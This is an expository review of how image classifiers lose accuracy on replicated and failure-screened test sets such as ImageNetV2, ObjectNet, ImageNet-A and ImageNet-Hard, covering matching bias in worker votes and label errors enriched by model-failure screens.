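Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. The table lists a few of these models and their ranks among all the models tested.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
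| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about what the winners of the 2013 and 2014 competitions scored on the original images. Recht and colleagues equated this drop with roughly five years of progress.

Overfitting to the test set does not appear to explain the lower scores on new images. Researchers had spent years choosing network designs and settings by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images, so some of the improvement might have applied only to those images. If so, later models should have lost the most on new images, because they came after more rounds of such choices. Instead, they lost slightly less than older models such as AlexNet, and the order of the models hardly changed.

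Recht and colleagues point out that reuse of the test set might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower all the new scores without changing the models' ranking. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. They held out five groups of 50,000 training images, added the validation images to the training data, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each group. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% on the held-out groups, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If reuse had made the validation images unusually easy, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out training images, unless reuse had affected both equally.

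### Three versions of the same test set

Researchers then began to suspect the photographs. Recht and colleagues had made three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same candidate images, varying only how the workers' votes decided which images to include. The name "ImageNetV2" usually refers to one of these, the matched version.

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
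|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as ImageNet, by class | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | Random choice among images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three test sets could be taken for careful copies of ImageNet. They use the same source, the same workers and the same hand review, and the typical image in each won a large majority of the workers' votes. Yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, which is as large as the range across the convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet. A team that had built only TopImages would have reported that ImageNet models generalise well.

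Selection frequency therefore has a large effect on accuracy, which makes the result for the matched version puzzling. Its selection frequencies were as high as ImageNet's, so it should have been about as easy for models as ImageNet. Simple interpolation between the other two versions suggests that a copy would have needed an average selection frequency of about 0.90 for models to match their original scores, but ImageNet's average was only 0.71. Recht and colleagues concluded that small differences in how people annotate images had shifted the distribution in a way that selection frequency did not capture.

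### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a more specific cause in the matching step. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of that share, so choosing images by this estimate brings in some whose estimates happen to be too high.

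They use coins to explain the problem. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. To build a copy of the first pile from the second, somebody flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. The kept coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but when flipped again, they land heads half the time. Studying the original flips would not reveal the mistake, because they were the basis for choosing the coins.

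ImageNet's photographs correspond loosely to the rigged coins, and the Flickr candidates to the fair ones. The ImageNet photographs had already passed a vote when the dataset was built, while the candidates were raw search results, most of them poor. If one picture from each source gets seven votes out of ten, the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be due to luck.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency, and suppose that *s* follows a beta distribution in both sources. A beta distribution is a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α+β). The candidates follow Beta(α, β) and ImageNet's images follow Beta(α+1, β), which is the distribution that would result if one worker had voted on each candidate and only the accepted ones had stayed. Now *n* workers vote on every image, and *k* of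 them select it. To make the tallies in the copy match ImageNet's, the copier keeps each candidate with a probability proportional to how much more common its tally is in ImageNet than among the candidates:

weight(k) = (share of ImageNet images with k votes) ÷ (share of candidates with k votes) = [(α+β)/α] × (k+α)/(n+α+β)

An image with true selection frequency *s* gets *ns* votes on average. The weight rises in a straight line with *k*, so the average weight for such an image comes from putting *ns* in place of *k*:

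average weight(s) = [(α+β)/α] × (ns+α)/(n+α+β)

With exact measurements, the weight would have been [(α+β)/α] × s, which turns the candidates' distribution into ImageNet's. The extra α in the numerator lets in images that exact matching would have left out. Multiplying the average weight by the candidates' distribution and separating the two terms gives

copy = n/(n+α+β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × the candidates' distribution

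The copy's true mean is a weighted average of the true means of ImageNet and the candidate pool. For example, suppose α = β = 2, which gives the candidates a true mean of 0.5, and ImageNet's true mean is 0.6. With ten workers, the copy's true mean is (10/14 × 0.6) + (4/14 × 0.5) = 0.571. With 40 workers, the weights are 40/44 and 4/44, and the mean is 0.591. More votes bring the copy's mean closer to ImageNet's, but no finite number makes them equal. The recorded tallies average 0.6 in both sets however few workers vote, so the copier sees a perfect match.

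The values of α and β are only for illustration, but the model predicts that fresh votes will be lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

### Fresh votes

Engstrom and colleagues collected those votes from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNetV2 and part of ImageNet. Each grid mixed ten ImageNet images, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 Flickr candidates and six controls, and workers could not tell which source an image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2's. ImageNetV2 was therefore 4.5 points below ImageNet, after having been two points above it in the earlier measurement.

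Both figures are much higher than the 71% and 73% of the original experiment, which raises the question of whether the new workers were simply doing a different job. Engstrom and colleagues had paid more and admitted only workers with good approval records. They doubted that this would favour one set over the other, but they also looked for the bias in the votes that Recht's team had collected, where no such difference could arise:

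- They repeated the matching with fewer of the original votes. Going from ten votes per image to five widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes is to blame.
- They matched on five votes per candidate and kept the others back. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes that had selected them and 0.69 on the votes kept back.
- They removed the worst candidates, using votes that played no part in the matching, and then matched as before. The resulting copy had nearly the same measured selection frequency as one from the full pool, but models scored about three points higher on it.

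The last result is hard to explain unless the matching failed. If it had worked, the quality of the leftover candidates would not have mattered.

The two-point difference in the held-back votes is smaller than the 4.5 points in the new data, even though matching on five votes should produce more bias than matching on ten. Careless workers could account for this. If half the workers had selected nothing, the difference between the averages would have halved even though the images were just as hard. The original data therefore confirm that the bias exists, but they contain too few votes per image to measure its size.

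### From selection frequency to accuracy

To convert the difference in votes into a difference in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a reweighted ImageNetV2, in which images count for more or less until their true selection frequencies have the same distribution as ImageNet's. The accuracy gap then splits into three parts:

total gap = (ImageNet accuracy − reweighted accuracy) + (reweighted accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy) + sampling error

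The middle part comes from the failed matching, and the first part is whatever selection frequency cannot explain. The researchers treat the sampling error as negligible. In an invented example, a model gets 80% of clear pictures right and 40% of unclear ones, in both sets, but clear pictures make up 90% of ImageNet and only 70% of the copy. The model scores 76% on ImageNet and 68% on the copy. Reweighting the copy so that clear pictures count for 90% of the total raises the model's score on it to 76%, so the failed matching explains the whole eight-point gap.

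True selection frequencies are unknown, so the reweighting has to rely on votes again, which reintroduces a milder form of the original problem. The team estimated the remaining gap in three ways, correcting for more of the noise each time.

| Method | Treatment of noise in the votes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | None | 11.7 points |
| Direct reweighting | Takes the share of 40 votes as exact | 5.7 points |
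| Jackknife | Leaves out one vote at a time, measures how the answer moves, and extrapolates to unlimited votes | 4.6 points |
| Fitted model | Estimates the distribution of true selection frequencies and how accuracy depends on them | 3.6 points |

The final estimate is that selection frequency explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. About three quarters of the 8.1 points comes from direct reweighting, which assumes only that 40 votes are less noisy than ten. The remaining two points depend on more assumptions. The jackknife works best if the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and here the bias seemed to deviate slightly from that, in a way that would make the jackknife correct too little. The fitted model assumes particular families of curves, although Engstrom and colleagues varied their flexibility and got similar answers. The claim that failed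 matching explains well over half of the drop is safer than the exact figure of 3.6.

Several things could explain the 3.6 points. Some workers click more readily than others whatever the picture, and the calculation leaves out this noise, which probably hides more of the same bias. ImageNet's images were also screened twice, by workers in about 2010 and again by the replication's workers, while ImageNetV2's were screened only by the later group. If standards changed in between, ImageNet's images meet both sets of standards and should be easier. The rest could be a real difference between the photographs or overfitting to the validation set. The calculation cannot separate these two because nobody has a fresh sample from ImageNet's original collection. It does weaken one argument against overfitting, since after the correction later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than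 on the old ones, although they don't clearly gain less either.

### Whether the new images are harder for people

Low selection frequency could mean that a picture is ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case a wrong prediction is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. It could also mean that the object is small or oddly posed, so a worker scanning 48 thumbnails misses it even though anyone looking carefully would recognise it. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 would then reflect a weakness in the models, even if it appears only because the matching failed.

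*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested people on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers first reviewed every label that 72 models had proposed for some 40,000 images from the two sets, marking each as right or wrong. Five of the researchers then trained on other ImageNet validation images, with practice rounds for dogs, monkeys and other confusing groups, and wrote a guide to the difficult classes. Each then classified the same 2,000 images, half from each set, shuffled together. They could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on an image. The scores below are multi-label accuracy.

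| Model or person | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp (EfficientNet-B8) | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

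On ImageNetV2, all five people scored within a point of their ImageNet accuracy, while the models in the study lost five to eight points. Near-perfect scores do not fully explain the people's smaller changes. Person A, the most informative case, made nearly twice as many errors as FixRes on ImageNet but beat it on ImageNetV2.

The test has some weaknesses. All five people tested co-wrote the study. Three of them had seen the test images during the labelling, although they then stayed away from the data for six months, and the other two (D and E) had equally steady scores. With 1,000 images per set, each person's score is uncertain by one or two points. The 1,000 new images may have come from any of the three versions of ImageNetV2, since the team had labelled all three. Going by the original results, an even mixture would have lowered models' top-1 accuracy by only about four points on average.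 Their accuracy fell by more than that even under the more forgiving multi-label scoring, so the sample probably came mostly or entirely from the matched version.

If Shankar and colleagues are right, the matching bias explains why ImageNetV2 is harder than ImageNet but does not justify the models' lower accuracy. Most of the drop comes from photographs that hurried workers select less often, and trained people recognise those photographs about as well as the rest. However, the bias means that the full drop of 11 to 14 points does not measure how much accuracy models lose on new photographs that are as clear as the originals. Engstrom and colleagues provide a better estimate of that loss, which is about a third as large.

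### Single-label scoring as a rival explanation

Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the drop to scoring. They argue that a larger share of images in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set have several valid labels, so more correct answers count as wrong under top-1 accuracy. When they score as many of a model's top guesses as the image has valid labels, instead of only the first guess, the gap between the two sets shrinks substantially. Some of the same researchers found in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls steadily as the number of possible labels rises.

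The scoring method clearly matters, since multi-label accuracy drops by only five to eight points. It is less clear that ImageNetV2 has many more multi-label images than ImageNet. Label counts vary with the annotators, so a fair comparison needs the same annotators for both sets. Anzaku and colleagues cite such a comparison from the human-accuracy study, in which 30.0% of a sample from ImageNet and 34.4% of a sample from ImageNetV2 had several valid labels. With 1,000 images in each sample, that difference is barely larger than chance would produce. Tsipras and colleagues had found that top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on multi-object images. At that rate, increasing the share of such images by 4.4 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point.

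The penalty per image could be larger on ImageNetV2 if its extra objects are more prominent. But the points that multi-label scoring recovers cannot be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency. Workers are likely to overlook the proposed object in cluttered pictures, so the two explanations probably apply to many of the same images.

### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2's makers tried to collect new test images without changing anything about the process, and afterwards had to work out what had differed. Barbu and colleagues chose in advance what to change when they built ObjectNet, where a chair may lie on its side in a bathroom. On the classes that the two datasets share, networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The choice of classes explains little of this drop, because the shared classes are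 only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to their controls on background, rotation and viewpoint. They also expected ObjectNet to be easier than ImageNet in one respect, because its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. But photographs from people's homes can differ from ImageNet's in ways the collection instructions didn't specify. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argues that home photographs show more clutter and more objects at once, whereas a typical ImageNet picture is a close view of one object. A model has to find the object before naming it, which is a different task from the one it was trained for.

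To measure the effect, Borji drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and gave six older networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. But his whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. The gain over the published scores was 10 to 15 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop.

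Neither figure isolates the effect of framing. Cropping removes the other objects in the scene, as Borji intended, but also most of the background, and unusual backgrounds were part of ObjectNet's design. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from reducing the shift that the benchmark was meant to measure. Cropping also indirectly affects scoring, because a model that names a lamp next to the target is marked wrong even though the lamp is in the image, and cropping out the lamp prevents this. Borji criticises both top-1 and top-5 accuracy for this reason, but ObjectNet has no multi-label annotations, so he could not measure how much this scoring lowers accuracy.

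A large gap remains under all of these readings. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, adds a generous 30 points to the published scores and still finds models at least 15 points below their ImageNet accuracy. Some of that gap may come from problems with the photographs and their labels. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects hidden behind the hand holding them, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and bed sheets. He gives examples but doesn't report how common these problems are.

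Human accuracy on ObjectNet would help show how much of the gap is due to the models, as it did for ImageNetV2. Borji reports that the ObjectNet team estimated it at around 95% from a pilot study in which people named the objects they saw in each image. This is easier than giving the one recorded label, because a person who lists a lamp, a table and a spatula is correct if any of them is the target. The 95% figure suggests that most of the objects are recognisable, but it cannot be compared directly with the models' top-1 scores.

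## Studies of test sets built from model failures

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D, unlike ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, were built by keeping images that chosen classifiers got wrong. Researchers often screen images this way when models score so well on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. However, scores on the new test set depend on which models were used for screening, and the process tends to keep images with wrong labels.

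| Set | Models used as filters | Image kept if | Human check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Two versions of ResNet-50 | Both fail on all ten crops, with at most 15% confidence in the right class | Graduate students picked each image |
| ImageNet-Hard | One CLIP model | It fails on all 324 views | Reviewers removed doubtful images |
| ImageNet-D | Four models | All four fail | People checked the generated images |

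ImageNet-A had the most demanding check. Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house", and the students memorised the remaining 200 classes so that they would notice a picture that fitted more than one. The work took several months. ImageNet-Hard's reviewers mostly removed bad images from those the screen had kept, which is easier than finding good ones but lets more mistakes through.

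### Scores depend on the filter model

The two ResNet-50s used to screen ImageNet-A score zero on it by construction. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it reached only 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got about 2%. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, and the team estimates that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A. The low scores therefore reflect weaknesses that many networks of the time shared, not just accidents of two training runs.

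Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against standard accuracy and found a sharp bend in the trend at ResNet-50. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. On test sets whose images were not selected using model failures, accuracy dropped less at first but recovered slowly with later models.

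A hypothetical example shows how a screen can produce such a bend. Suppose ResNet-50 gets 900 of 1,000 candidate images right, and the benchmark keeps the 100 it gets wrong. A newer model gets 920 right, including 40 of ResNet-50's 100 failures, but misses 20 images that ResNet-50 got right. The newer model is only two percentage points more accurate on the full pool, yet it scores 40% on the benchmark, where ResNet-50 scores zero. Its 20 new mistakes don't count against it because the screen removed those images. A model that solved 20 of the failures and made 20 new mistakes would be no more accurate than ResNet-50 on the full pool but would still score 20% on the benchmark.

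Something similar happened with Swag, a screened test of common-sense reasoning about text. Taori and colleagues note that the best model scored 59% when Swag came out, while a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 public classifiers on 600 ImageNet-A images, and the best scored 91.5%. Recent models do recognise these images, so the progress is real. But the rise from 2% to over 90% is weak evidence of how much models have improved on photographs chosen without regard to ResNet-50's failures.

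A test set built from one model's failures puts that model at a permanent disadvantage. ResNet-50, the filter for ImageNet-A, came last of the 103 models on the ImageNet-A sample, and CLIP ViT-L/14, the filter for ImageNet-Hard, came last on ImageNet-Hard. AlexNet ranks above that CLIP model on ImageNet-Hard, even though AlexNet gets 56.5% on ImageNet's validation images and the CLIP model gets 75.5%. This ranking clearly doesn't show that AlexNet is more robust, but a misleadingly low rank is harder to recognize when a model only resembles the filter.

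### CounterAnimal and CLIP's weaknesses

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual robustness sets favour CLIP because they were designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. They built CounterAnimal to expose weaknesses in CLIP. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear or wrongly labelled ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with terms such as water, snow or grass. They then tested one small CLIP model, trained on 400 million web images from the LAION collection. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which this model did best in an "easy" group and those with the background on which it did worst in a "hard" group. They kept only animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five points, which left 45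 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

The table gives some of the results. All the models except ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, are vision transformers.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (the filter) | CLIP, LAION, 400 million images | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
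| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, filtered web data (DataComp) | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

The filter model has the largest drop in accuracy of any model Wang and colleagues tested. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, because a background on which the filter happened to do badly in this sample was more likely to become the hard group. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their study of scale by leaving out models that share the filter's architecture or training data. Other CLIP models also lose a lot of accuracy, so the weaknesses are not unique to the filter.

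Wang and colleagues also say that ImageNet-trained models are more robust to the spurious correlations in CounterAnimal. Among models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs, the ImageNet-trained ones score higher on the hard photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 trails the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 by 4.7 points on the hard set, and the CLIP model trained on filtered data trails ConvNeXt-L by 1.6. But the team searched for pairs of animal and background that trouble CLIP and made no such search for ImageNet-trained models, so one would expect roughly this result even if both kinds of model relied on backgrounds equally. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses that earlier tests missed, but like ImageNet-A, it can't establish which kind of model is more fragile overall.

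It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture, to cut out each animal and place it on a plain grey background. For a large CLIP model, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The gap should have nearly vanished if backgrounds explained all of it.

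The 8.5 comes from choosing the cut-out region for which CLIP gave the right answer the highest probability. A method that didn't use the answer left 8.8, so this choice hardly matters. Cut-outs are imperfect, and an animal's outline can carry some trace of its surroundings. Still, the simplest reading is that the hard photographs are harder in other ways too, because choosing groups by a model's accuracy picks up every such difference. For example, the easy vultures are against the sky and the hard ones are in trees, so they probably differ in pose as well as background.

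The same treatment had a different effect on ImageNet-D. On its images with unusual backgrounds, cropping to the object, again without using the correct label, raised CLIP's accuracy from 17.6% to 60.4%. The backgrounds apparently caused most of those failures, although cropping also makes the object larger. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) separates the effects of background and object more directly by generating several backgrounds for each picture and using the same ones for all 33 classes.

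### How a screen collects wrong labels

Benchmark makers usually assume that an image is hard if models repeatedly get it wrong. A wrong label also produces repeated failure, since a model is marked right only if it makes the same mistake. Guo measured how often this happens by running screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled in two projects, ReImageNet and ReaL. He used ReImageNet as the main standard and ReaL as a second one. ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about 2% of the images, which he set aside. Of the rest, 11.1% had a wrong label.

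He used the 103 classifiers, which fall into three families, as filters. He studied the effect with 66 models trained on ImageNet's labels. He held out 22 models that match images to class names, as CLIP does, and 14 that were pretrained on very large datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

All 66 models failed on 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. Of the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61% had a wrong label. The figure was 69% using ReaL's labels.

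The increase follows from simple counting. Suppose there are N images and a share π of them have wrong labels. The screen keeps a share c of the mislabelled images and a share f of all images. It then keeps πcN mislabelled images out of fN in total, so

error share among kept images = π × c ÷ f

or, in words, the base rate times the share of mislabelled images kept, divided by the share of all images kept. The error share rises whenever c is larger than f. Here π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and the error share is 61%, which gives

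c = 0.61 × 0.038 ÷ 0.111 ≈ 0.21

About 21% of the mislabelled images survived, compared with about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038 ÷ 0.889), so a mislabelled image was about twelve times as likely to survive. The other 79% of mislabelled images dropped out because at least one of the 66 models predicted the incorrect label recorded for them, which fits the earlier finding that models learn ImageNet's labelling errors.

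Only 11% of the remaining images were the kind a benchmark's makers want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models could name. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. On 71% of all the remaining images, at least one model named something that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture.

The 61% may be somewhat too high because annotators for both relabellings saw model suggestions, which could sway them most on difficult images like these. The two relabellings also disagree on 14% of all images about whether the recorded label is right. But the bias would have to be very large for the true figure to be near 11%.

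Guo also used a simple method of searching for label errors, which ranked the images by the average probability the 66 models assigned to the recorded label. Of the images with the lowest averages, Guo took as many as the failure screen had selected. 58% of these had wrong labels, and 77% had also been selected by the screen. A strict failure screen therefore selects largely the same images as a label-error detector, but those images stay in the benchmark.

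### Predicting the error share

Guo ran 482 screens with the 66 models, making them stricter by adding models, by giving each model more views of an image, or both. The fewer images a screen kept, the more of them were mislabelled. He fitted this relation with a power law:

log c = a + b log f

Putting this into the formula for the error share gives

error share = π × eᵃ × f^(b−1)

For screens that add models, a is 0.389 and b is 0.581, so the error share rises by a factor of 2^(1−b), or 1.34, each time the number of surviving images halves. For screens that add views to one model, the factor is 1.49.

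Guo applied ImageNet-D's selection rule to the validation images, using three CLIP models and an ordinary ResNet-50. The rule kept 10.8% of the images. For that fraction, the curve predicts an error share of 0.111 × 1.476 × 0.108^(−0.419), or about 42%. The measured share was 41.4%.

The curve also predicted the results of 394 screens built from the 36 held-out models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. These screens used the same images and labels as the fitting, which made them easier to predict. The replays of published rules and the screens on ImageNetV2 are harder tests.

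| Screen | Images kept | Error share predicted | Error share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, all 1,000 answers | 6.9% | about 32% | 28.1% |
| ImageNetV2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNetV2, at least 50 of 66 models fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
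| ImageNetV2, all 66 models fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The large miss on ImageNet-A's rule comes from its short list of allowed answers. If a model would have confused a picture with one of the other 800 classes, the rule excludes that answer, and the model often chooses the recorded label instead. This seems to happen about as often for correct labels as for wrong ones, so the rule keeps far fewer images, but the share with wrong labels stays about the same. The rule also keeps many pictures of small objects. In the correctly labelled images it keeps, the labelled object fills a median of 21% of the frame, compared with 44% in pictures of these classes generally.

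On ImageNetV2, the curve predicts too few mislabelled images for strict screens, according to the human relabelling that Guo used. He also had two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge a sample of the images. By their corrected verdicts, 53% of the images that all 66 models missed were mislabelled, slightly below the curve's prediction of 58%. The enrichment is large either way, but whether the curve is too low or too high depends on which labels one trusts.

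CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, is a clearer case of underestimation. Only 0.8% of its test labels differ from the most common answer among about 50 people. Yet Guo's strictest screens with his most accurate filters kept 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Across 200 screens, the curve was off by an average of 10.1 points. This is probably because good CIFAR-10 models hardly ever misclassify a correctly labelled image, so the screens keep few of them.

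ImageNet may be following the same trend. Wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes that AlexNet makes on its own, and 42% of those that the most accurate of the 66 models makes on its own. Researchers who filter images with today's best models should expect more label errors than those who used ResNet-50, even before tightening the filter further.

### Audits of the published sets

The replays measure what a rule lets through on ImageNet's validation images, not the error rates of the released benchmarks, which use other images that people then checked. The 41.4% for ImageNet-D's rule, for instance, is not an estimate of the error rate in ImageNet-D, whose labels come from the prompts given to an image generator.

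About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so the labels on that half can be checked directly. Guo matched 5,646 of its images to validation originals by comparing thumbnails, and ReImageNet had a definite annotation for 5,464 of them. Of these, 32% contained none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% remaining label noise from their own inspection but did not describe the inspection, so the two figures are hard to compare.

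For the other half, mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, Guo had one volunteer label 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and judged 41% of those to have a wrong label. That share was 34% for sketches and 66% for the 32 ObjectNet images. An ObjectNet label records what the photographer was holding or had placed in the scene, so some labels judged wrong may be correct but name an object that nobody else can recognise. Weighting the results for the two halves by size gives about 36% wrong labels for ImageNet-Hard as a whole.

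The same volunteer found a much lower rate of wrong labels in ImageNet-A. Of the 140 images the volunteer decided on, out of 200, 10% were mislabelled, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, and it is consistent with Volkov and colleagues' lower bound of 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the set. Guo concludes that ImageNet-A shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels, but a modest enrichment is still possible. ImageNet's own error rate for these 200 classes is only 6.5%, and if all 60 undecided images had wrong labels, the rate for ImageNet-A would be 37%. Nobody knows how many of the original downloads had wrong labels either, so the combined effect of the screen and the students on the error rate can't be measured.

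Careful selection by people is the most plausible reason for ImageNet-A's better labels. Guo found a similar pattern in tests that ask questions about pictures. In VQA v2, fewer than half of the ten annotators gave the official answer for 19% of all questions and for 66% of the questions that all six of his models failed. AdVQA also keeps questions that fooled a model, but people rejected the invalid ones. Its share of disputed answers was 10.5%, lower than in VQA v2, which was not screened this way.

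The volunteer's judgments are the weakest part of these audits. To check them, Guo mixed in 30 ImageNet pictures for which both relabellings agreed on whether the label was correct. The volunteer decided on 29 and never called a correct label wrong, but missed four of 14 wrong ones. Correcting for these misses raises the estimated share of wrong labels to 57% for the non-ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard and 14% for ImageNet-A, though a correction based on 14 pictures is very rough. The vision-language judges could not replace the volunteer on ImageNet-A, where they found only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer found.

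### What corrected labels change

The effect of corrected labels on accuracy depends on the scoring rule. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raises the best model from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this lenient rule still accepts the original labels that were wrong. A strict rule accepts only classes that are in the picture and leaves out images with none. On the remaining images, the same model goes from 64.3% to 65.3%. About a quarter of its former errors now count as correct, but 13% of its former successes now count as errors because the model had named things that weren't there.

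Model rankings change little even though a third of the set's labels are wrong. Guo measures the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moves more than two places, and tau is 0.93, which means that about 96% of model pairs keep their order.

Effective robustness is more sensitive because it compares a model with a trend. Guo fitted the trend to the models trained on ImageNet's labels and computed how far the 22 image-text models lay above or below it. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, the image-text models averaged 3.7 points below the trend with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. Correcting the answers therefore changes whether these models appear less or more robust than their ImageNet accuracy suggests.

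The average's change from negative to positive is less certain than its rise. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. On the other half, it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but those corrections came from the two vision-language judges, which chose among classes proposed by other models, including one image-text model. The two halves had very different averages even before the corrections, so the sign of the overall average depends partly on how many sketches and ObjectNet photographs the benchmark contains.

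Guo also kept ImageNet's original labels for standard accuracy throughout. Relabelling helps image-text models more than ImageNet-trained ones on ImageNet too, so correcting the labels in both test sets would probably raise the image-text models' effective robustness by less than he reports. In addition, ImageNet-Hard keeps images that CLIP failed on, so models that share CLIP's mistakes should fall below the trend even if every label were right.

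### Auditing a screen before release

Guo proposes that anyone building a benchmark from model failures first run the same screen on ImageNet's validation images and report how many of the images it keeps are mislabelled. His tool, ScreenAudit, calculates this under both relabellings and warns the user if the screen restricts the possible answers, as ImageNet-A's does. It can also predict the mislabelled share from the share of images kept and a rough base rate, with a margin of four points either way. That margin comes almost entirely from screens on the validation images, and the predictions were off by more than twice as much on average for CIFAR-10 and ImageNetV2. For a new source of images, Guo therefore recommends checking a sample of the kept images by hand. He planned to release the code later.

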